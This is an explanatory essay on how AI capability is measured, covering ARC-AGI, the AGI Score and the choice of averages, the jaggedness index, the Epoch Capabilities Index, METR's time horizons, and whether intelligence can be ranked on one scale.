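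A better sign of whether gaps are becoming rarer is how hard designers have to make puzzles to find them. People took half a minute on an average ARC-AGI-1 task, five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2 and about eight minutes to complete a game in ARC-AGI-3. Their success rate also fell, from 64% to about 60% and then to 42% on the public games. These figures are only roughly comparable, because a game has at least six levels and the groups of people differed. Still, they suggest that "easy for humans" describes the newer puzzles less well, and that it now takes a harder puzzle to defeat the best models. The car-wash question shows that short, easy questions can still defeat models, at least those from the first half of 2026.

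After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI, and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. For the next generation of tests, it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger already refer to a test of open-ended innovation as ARC-AGI-4 in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Such a test would need a different human baseline, since few members of the public could produce a worthwhile innovation in a 20-minute session.

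## The AGI Score and the jaggedness index

Each ARC-AGI test measures one kind of ability, working out an unfamiliar rule. Other researchers have tried to summarize a system's whole range of abilities in a number. The AGI Score is an average over ten abilities, while the jaggedness index measures how far apart a system's strengths and weaknesses are.

### Ten abilities from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its AGI Score is a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. The score covers ten domains worth 10% each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

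| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts about the world, including common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
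| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The tasks in this domain include recalling the name of someone met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

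GPT-5's scores are also uneven within the other domains. It got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, which includes a card-sorting game where the player has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It also got none of the 4% for avoiding made-up facts. The test for this includes a question about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

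The AGI Score is a list of tasks with examples, and people grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different scores. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the official scores can't show whether newer models have filled any of the gaps.

### How the average changes the result

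GPT-5's 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten domain scores, which are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 when each domain is marked out of 100. The arithmetic mean belongs to a family of averages called power means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. Lowering *p* gives the weakest scores more influence, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, the capability floor.

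| Average | *p* | GPT-5, all ten domains | GPT-5, without memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57% | 63% |
| Power mean | ½ | 49% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 53% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0% | 30% |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean of its domain scores but nowhere near it by the geometric mean. Nearly all of this gap comes from one domain, memory storage. Without it, the two means are only about five points apart, even though the other nine scores range from 30 to 100.

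The zero is also less certain than it looks. Graders award whole percentage points, and Hendrycks and colleagues elsewhere describe the storage score as "near 0%". A storage score of 1% would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 39%, but its arithmetic mean by only a tenth of a point. Hand grading can't reliably distinguish 0% from 1%, so the geometric mean is a poor measure of a profile that contains a zero.

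The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault. Suppose a new model was identical to GPT-5 except that it scored 30% for storage. Being able to remember things from one day to the next would change what the model could be used for, but its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

The result also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would be 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say other choices could be reasonable.

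### When a strength can make up for a weakness

The exponent *p* determines how easily one ability can make up for another. If a system loses a little on an ability with score *s*ⱼ, then to keep its average the same it has to gain

(*s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ)^(1−*p*)

times as much on an ability with score *s*ᵢ. GPT-5 has 30% for speed and 90% for general knowledge. Under the arithmetic mean, one point of knowledge makes up for one lost point of speed. It takes about three points under the geometric mean and nine under the harmonic mean. When *p* is zero or below, nothing can make up for a score of zero.

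No single value of *p* is right for every task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that someone who tends to forget what they meant to do can get by with structured planning, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive a car without having learned the movements. An average meant to describe general intelligence has to assume that strengths make up for weaknesses to the same degree in both kinds of task.

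The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Each of the ten domains contributes at most 10%, so a system can reach 100% only with full marks in all ten, and then every average is 100%. The choice only affects how close an incomplete system's score is to 100%.

The limit on each domain also restricts how much a strength in one can hide weaknesses in others. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so getting better at it would not raise the total. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can still hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would have an AGI Score of 90%, yet a kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. The researchers compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and recommend publishing the whole profile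 along with the score.

### A proposal to replace the arithmetic mean

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a score for general intelligence should require adequate ability in every essential area. He considers the minimum too strict, because it doesn't change until the weakest ability improves, and the arithmetic mean too lenient. His alternative is to calculate the power mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and average the results:

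½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*.

This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%. By the same method, the system with amnesia would score about 38% instead of 90%.

Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks so the formula still works. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the exact answer is zero. If he had used one billionth, the mean would be about 8%. His combined score is less sensitive to this choice, and GPT-5 would still get about 22% with an exact zero.

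His main argument is that human abilities depend on one another. A weak working memory can hold back reasoning, for example, which supports a stricter average. He also points out that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. This is weaker evidence, because two abilities can go together in people without either being necessary for the other. AI systems also seem able to combine strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in people, such as excellent mathematics and no memory of yesterday.

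A strict average also gives awkward results for people. A well-educated deaf person would score close to zero for auditory processing, so the geometric mean would rate them far below a hearing person of mediocre ability. Few people would accept this as a measure of general intelligence. It is more reasonable to say that being unable to hear limits performance on some tasks and is irrelevant to others.

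The problem gets worse if we apply the strict average to finer divisions. Fourati shows that GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 5% if we take the geometric mean of the domain's five skills, because one of them, adaptation, scores zero. Its 60% for auditory processing falls to almost zero, partly because the model can't judge music. A finer list will nearly always contain more zeros, so a strict average can make almost any system look incompetent.

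Fourati also tried his method on 17 ordinary benchmarks, where the choice of average can change which model ranks higher. From the scores he lists, GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 57%. But Claude leads 42% to 40% on the geometric mean and 17% to 11% on the harmonic mean. One reason is that GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, while Claude scored 36.2%.

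The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to MathArena Apex, a set of difficult contest problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. A score of 2.0% would have raised its harmonic mean over all 17 benchmarks from 11% to 16%. But most people would fail these problems too. The AGI Score uses an educated adult as its standard, whereas 100% on these benchmarks only means that every answer is right. Their harmonic mean can therefore be low because the model has a real weakness or because a test is very hard.

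As further support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 scores and the 24% figure measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and its profile seems unlikely to have become balanced to the same extent.

### Whether workarounds count

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to get around a weakness. Many models can take in very long texts at once, so developers give them a record of earlier work instead of a lasting memory. They also connect models to search tools because models can't reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds brittle. Rereading a long record takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that depend on days or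 weeks of accumulated experience.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and testing the model alone would not show how the system performs in use. The researchers admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, much like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

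A researcher who wants to know what a model lacks should test it without workarounds, but anyone judging what a system could achieve should include them. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a better memory can matter. But the benchmark's games are short, so the results don't answer the objection about tasks that last for weeks.

### How the jaggedness index works

An average can't show how uneven a system's scores are. A system that scores 50% in every domain has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 100% in half of them and zero in the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore measure the unevenness separately.

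They first express each score in human standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores usually differ from the average. If the model scores *x* on a task where people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, then

*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*.

A score of +1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues then clip the scores at a limit, such as 3, so that +8 becomes +3 and −8 becomes −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores *z*′ over all *N* tasks:

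*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*z*′ᵢ − *z̄*′)²),

where *z̄*′ is their mean. With only two tasks, *J* is simply half the difference between the two scores.

| | AIME mathematics | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Mean | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tasks, but by much more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak. Its mean therefore rose while its index fell by about 0.6, which means its performance was less uneven across these two tasks.

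Two tasks are far too few to draw any conclusion about Gemini in general. Adding a third task on which Gemini 3 Pro does badly could reverse the result. Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, and they have not estimated the index for any model over a full set of abilities.

The two tasks also use different human baselines, strong students for AIME and ordinary adults for ARC-AGI-1. If ordinary adults had provided both baselines, both models would probably have reached the limit of +3 on AIME. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

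The index does not measure how good a system is. A value of zero means that the system is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task, so a uniformly terrible system gets the same index as a uniformly brilliant one. The profile +3, +3, +3 and −2 has an index of about 2.17, and so does −3, −3, −3 and +2. Anyone using the index needs the mean as well, and preferably the profile. Morris and colleagues also want to track the capability floor, partly for safety.

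One advantage of the jaggedness index over a strict average, such as the geometric mean, is that it can describe a profile of scores measured in standard deviations. These scores are often negative, and a geometric mean requires scores with a meaningful zero and no negative values. The index also doesn't require researchers to decide how much a strength should make up for a weakness.

### Why neither number shows how high a peak is

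Neither number measures how far a system's best ability exceeds human ability. The AGI Score gives no extra credit for ability beyond that of a proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5 gets the full 10% for mathematics, and so would a system able to prove theorems that no living mathematician could. A perfect score would show that a system had no important gaps compared with such an adult, but not that it was superhuman at anything.

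Clipping has a similar effect on the jaggedness index. Morris and colleagues clip scores because a few enormous ones would otherwise dominate the index, and because the formula doesn't work for tasks that no person can do. They admit that clipping imposes a "somewhat arbitrary ceiling" and suggest setting the ceiling at a meaningful human level, such as the best 1% or 0.1% of people.

Even a sensible limit can make the trend misleading. Suppose a system is four standard deviations above people at coding and average at planning. Its clipped scores are 3 and 0, so *J* is 1.5. Its successor is 20 standard deviations above people at coding and one above at planning, so its clipped scores are 3 and 1, and *J* is 1.0. *J* falls as if the new system were less jagged, although the gap between its two abilities has grown from four standard deviations to 19.

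Clipping can also hide how severe a weakness is. On easy tasks nearly everyone does well, so the human standard deviation is small and a moderate failure gives a very low score. If people averaged 95% at reading clocks with a standard deviation of five points, a model that read 80% of clocks correctly would score −3. A model that read only half correctly would score −9, but clipping would raise that to −3. Many of the failures that make AI look jagged are on easy tasks like this.

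A model can reach the maximum score on a test before the limit applies. With the human figures that Morris and colleagues use, full marks would be +2.50 on AIME but only +1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with full marks on both tests would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47. Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, is already close to the highest value that test allows.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing a system with people separately on each of ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and awareness of its own thinking, rather than giving it a single number. They would compare it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, doing the same tasks under the same conditions. A system that beat 70% of them at reasoning would be at the 70th percentile for that faculty.

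This would supply the human data that the AGI Score lacks. It would also prevent strength in one faculty from making up for weakness in another, because Burnell and colleagues look for systems that are above the median, or at the 99th percentile, in all ten faculties. Most people would fail even the lower standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. The faculties are related, so the true share is larger.

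Percentiles also have a ceiling, so a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample ranks the same as one that beats them by a huge margin. The sample may not include the best people in the world, either. Burnell and colleagues say that even a result at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny. So far they have published only invented profiles to illustrate the method, and they don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce real ones.

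### Measured profiles for workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published profiles estimated from the performance of six real systems. They compare a profile to knowing that an athlete can clear a two-metre bar, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts.

The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate nearly 20,000 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much each required of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities because the raters disagreed too much and merged others that usually appeared together, which left eight. A statistical model then estimated each system's level on all eight from its right and wrong answers.

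| Ability | Mean level of six systems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers when needed (six systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | 5.59 | 6.25 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 4.79 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 5.03 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 4.90 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 2.67 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 4.25 | 57.3% |
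| Reasoning about means and ends | 1.22 | 1.44 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 0.27 | 45.8% |

Every system's weaker abilities included object permanence, the understanding that people and things still exist when they are out of sight. Prunty and colleagues found that the systems had similarly shaped profiles, with the largest differences in planning and in controlling information.

The estimated levels look much more jagged than the raw results. They run from 0.29 to 5.59, while the share of correct answers varies only from 46% to 65%. Most questions need several abilities at once, so the statistical model infers which one caused a failure by assuming that the weakest ability counts most. Prunty and colleagues chose the strength of this assumption because it worked well on simulated systems, but they have not checked it against real tasks. They also defined the levels separately for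 each ability, so a 4 for language and a 4 for planning need not represent the same amount of skill.

They then asked 410 employees which abilities mattered for their most important work activities. They used the answers as weights in a power mean, with *p* = 0, to estimate how well each system suited 18 activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18. When they varied *p*, it stayed first in all but administrative work, where it lost its lead at the most lenient setting. The choice of *p* mattered little because most activities needed similar abilities, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was at or near the top in most of those abilities.

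This does not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do the work. The employees said how important each ability was but not how much of it a task required, so a system could rank first and still fall short. Most of the questions were text, and the systems had no tools or external memory. The profiles also do not show whether a system is better than people at anything, because Prunty and colleagues have not yet measured human profiles on the same scale. They suggest doing so with a subset of the same questions.

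The employees' weights may also understate the importance of the systems' weakest abilities. Few employees chose object permanence or spatial reasoning as important to their work, probably because people use both without noticing. Such abilities get almost no weight in the average, even if a system could not do the job without them.

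## One-number measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon

The AGI Score covers two models so far, and the profiles by Prunty and colleagues cover six. People arguing about how fast AI is improving usually quote one of two other measures, which cover far more systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems.

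### How the index works

A simple average of benchmark scores is only fair if every model has been tested on the same benchmarks, and most have not. Old models would score close to zero on today's hardest tests, and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones, so researchers often don't run those combinations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The paper is by researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress.

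Their method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. If some students sat both exams, their marks show how much harder one was than the other, and everyone can then go on the same scale. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

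A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. The fitting procedure adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computing power used to train them.

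Benchmark scores determine only the differences between models, so the index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The current version uses 41 benchmarks. Two of them, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

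### Opposite profiles with the same index

Suppose a coding test and a vision test both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 80% on coding and 20% on vision, while Model B scores 20% on coding and 80% on vision. For each model, the capability that best fits its two scores is 150. The formula then predicts 50% on each test for both models, so all four predictions are wrong by 30 points.

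A real model has more scores, so a single failure is even harder to see. A model that scores 80% on each of 20 tests like these has an index of about 163.9 under the least-squares fit from the original paper. If it instead scores zero on one of them, its index only falls to about 161.5. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, which would probably lower the index slightly more. Either way, the drop is small compared with the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, even if the failed test measures an ability that a job requires.

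Ho and colleagues found milder versions of this in real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

As with any list of tasks, the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that is good at those has an advantage.

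### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The probability of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

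*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. The slope *β* determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. In 2025, METR estimated that *β* averages roughly 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work by itself. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR hires start without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

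METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on its original tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A user therefore can't assume that it has an even chance on any given two-hour task, or use the horizon to work out which of these groups a new task belongs to.

### Reading the curve at 80%

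A model that fails half the time is of limited use for work that is hard to check, so METR also publishes the length of task at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives the length for any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* / 2^(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β*).

With *β* at 0.6 and GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, the results are:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
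| 80% | 28 minutes |
| 90% | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 41 seconds |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a measured value of 25 minutes at 80%, so the formula is close there. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Changing the required success rate can also change which model has the longest time horizon. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest at 50%, at 1 hour and 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 32 minutes for o3. At 80%, Grok 4 fell behind o3 and Claude Opus 4, which tied for the longest at 20 minutes.

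Even an 80% success rate is low for a plan with several steps. If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time and nobody can repair a failed one, the plan succeeds about a third of the time.

### Other kinds of work

METR's own tasks are nearly all about software, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks to cover other areas. It reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and mathematics contests, doubling every two to six months.

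Horizons for operating a computer visually, by clicking through websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, so the models were about two years behind in this area. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months each. If the growth rates stay similar, the ratio between the two horizons stays about the same. For example, if a model's horizon is 100 minutes for coding and two minutes for using a computer, and both double four times, the coding horizon becomes about 27 hours and the other becomes 32 minutes. The model has improved greatly at both, but it is as lopsided as before because its coding horizon is still 50 times as long.

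OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined on the computer-use benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking would be a good example of a weak link, since a model could plan the whole task correctly and still fail because it missed a button. However, METR notes that it might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's structure as text.

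Tesla's self-driving software improved far more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. A time horizon made little sense for questions about videos, because a video's length barely predicted difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81.7% right for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR found a similar problem with freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not predict whether o1 could do it.

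These estimates are rough because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and for some METR had only a total score and had to assume the slope. METR also expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks, and the gap may vary between areas. None of the nine benchmarks tests much of the work in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

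### The longest measurements

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

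Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that puts the time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, whereas METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025.

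The update includes longer tasks, which should make a time horizon of a week more meaningful than under the old set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer, so some of their human times may be less certain than those of the short tasks, which people could finish in an afternoon.

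The update also covers work that calls for judgement, where models did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had previously found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that horizons are far shorter on AI companies' real research tasks.

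The difficulty of tasks for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time they take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can hide periods when progress was easier or harder.

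### Kelly's objection to a single scale

In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of ranking minds. He argues that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at other things. In Kelly's view, AI systems will be better than people in some ways and worse in others, so it is more accurate to call them different than smarter.

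*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton's CITP Blog, argues that the essay is unconvincing. One problem is that a comparison doesn't always need a single scale. If one chess player is better than another at openings, tactics and endgames, she is the better player, however we weigh the three. Similarly, a system that beat the best humans at every task would be smarter than people even if intelligence had a hundred dimensions. The objection only works when people are better at some tasks and the system is better at others, which is true of every current system.

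Kelly doesn't expect a machine to be ahead at everything, because engineers have to make trade-offs. He argues that a machine that does every job will do each one less well than a machine built for that job. This is often true, but people also have to make trade-offs. A general system could be worse than a specialised program at every task and still be better than any person at every task.

He also wrote that he could find no measure by which AI's power was doubling at regular intervals. The time horizon has since become such a measure for software tasks, though Fithian's results show that successive doublings of the time tasks take humans do not represent equal increases in ability.

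### How much one factor explains

A model's rank on one benchmark is a fairly good guide to its rank on another, which would not be the case if its abilities were largely independent. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

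Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first component explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model with a high value tended to do well on all the benchmarks.

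The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data would produce. Models with a high value did well on tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and badly on vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst's colleague recognised this pattern as Claude, so the article named it "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and GPT-5 had the lowest. The remaining components looked like noise.

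The true shared factor may be somewhat weaker than this, because many scores were missing and the analysis estimated each one from the five most similar cases, which tends to make models look more consistent than they are. Earlier studies disagreed on the number of factors. In 2023, Ilić found one general factor in language models' scores, while Burnell and others found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

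*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies similar methods to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Krakauer notes that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. For example, ten models that could only do arithmetic and algebra might show a perfect correlation between those two skills, but none of them would be generally intelligent.

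### Why the scores rise together

Much of the correlation probably comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, a car from 2020 is safer, more reliable and more economical than one from 1960, so these qualities correlate across the decades. Among cars on sale today, a buyer may still have to give up some economy for safety.

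The Claudiness article describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

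In the deep world, a high index would be good evidence that a model could also handle an unfamiliar, untested kind of task, whereas in the contingent world it would mostly show where the developer had invested. The article slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The article describes this evidence as weak, but the history of ARC-AGI also fits the contingent explanation, since models that did well on one version did badly on the next when it was new.

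### A person on the models' scale

Even a strong general factor among models would answer only part of Kelly's objection. It would justify ranking models against each other, but Kelly objected to a ranking that includes people.

Suppose three models and a person take a science test with a difficulty of 135 and a puzzle test with a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. The models' scores fit the formula perfectly:

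| | Science | Puzzles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 38% | 12% | 130 |
| Model 2 | 62% | 27% | 140 |
| Model 3 | 82% | 50% | 150 |
| Person | 27% | 73% | 142.5 |

The two tests rank the models in exactly the same order, so one factor describes the models completely, but it describes the person very badly. The person's index would be 125 from the science score alone, below all three models, and 160 from the puzzle score alone, above all three. The best single value is 142.5, between Model 2 and Model 3, although the person isn't between them on either test. Adding more models like these would make the general factor look better supported without making the person's index any more accurate.

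The time horizon also has this problem, even though its units are hours of human work, because those hours only describe the tasks. METR takes its human times mainly from people who succeeded, while a model with a one-week horizon fails on about half of the tasks of that length. To say that the model was better than people at week-long tasks, METR would also need to know how often skilled people fail at them, and how the model's successful results compare in quality with theirs.

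Correlations also can't reveal a weakness that all the models share equally, because principal component analysis only explains differences between models. A benchmark on which every model scored zero would contribute nothing to any component, even if most people found it easy. The weakness could appear in the analysis only after some models improved on the benchmark.

### What a high index supports

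The index is most useful for predicting how a model will do relative to other models. Ho and colleagues tested it against METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models to fit a formula and the rest to check it. On their original scale, where GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, the formula is

horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

A formula based on the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates METR's time horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for a formula based on GPQA Diamond, a single test of difficult science questions. So if a new model has a much higher index than an old one, we can reasonably expect it to do better on most tests like those in the index, including some that haven't been run on it.

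The Epoch Capabilities Index does not show that a model is superhuman on average, because it includes no human baseline. A model can also be superhuman at a task without a high index. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own area, and the Go program KataGo would be an extreme case.

A model can score high on either measure and still have several kinds of weakness. It may be poor at a whole area, such as vision, and make up for it elsewhere. It may fail on particular tasks in an area where it is usually good, as GPT-5 did on a third of the two-hour tasks. It may also lack an ability that the benchmarks don't cover, or cover only with questions that a computer can mark.

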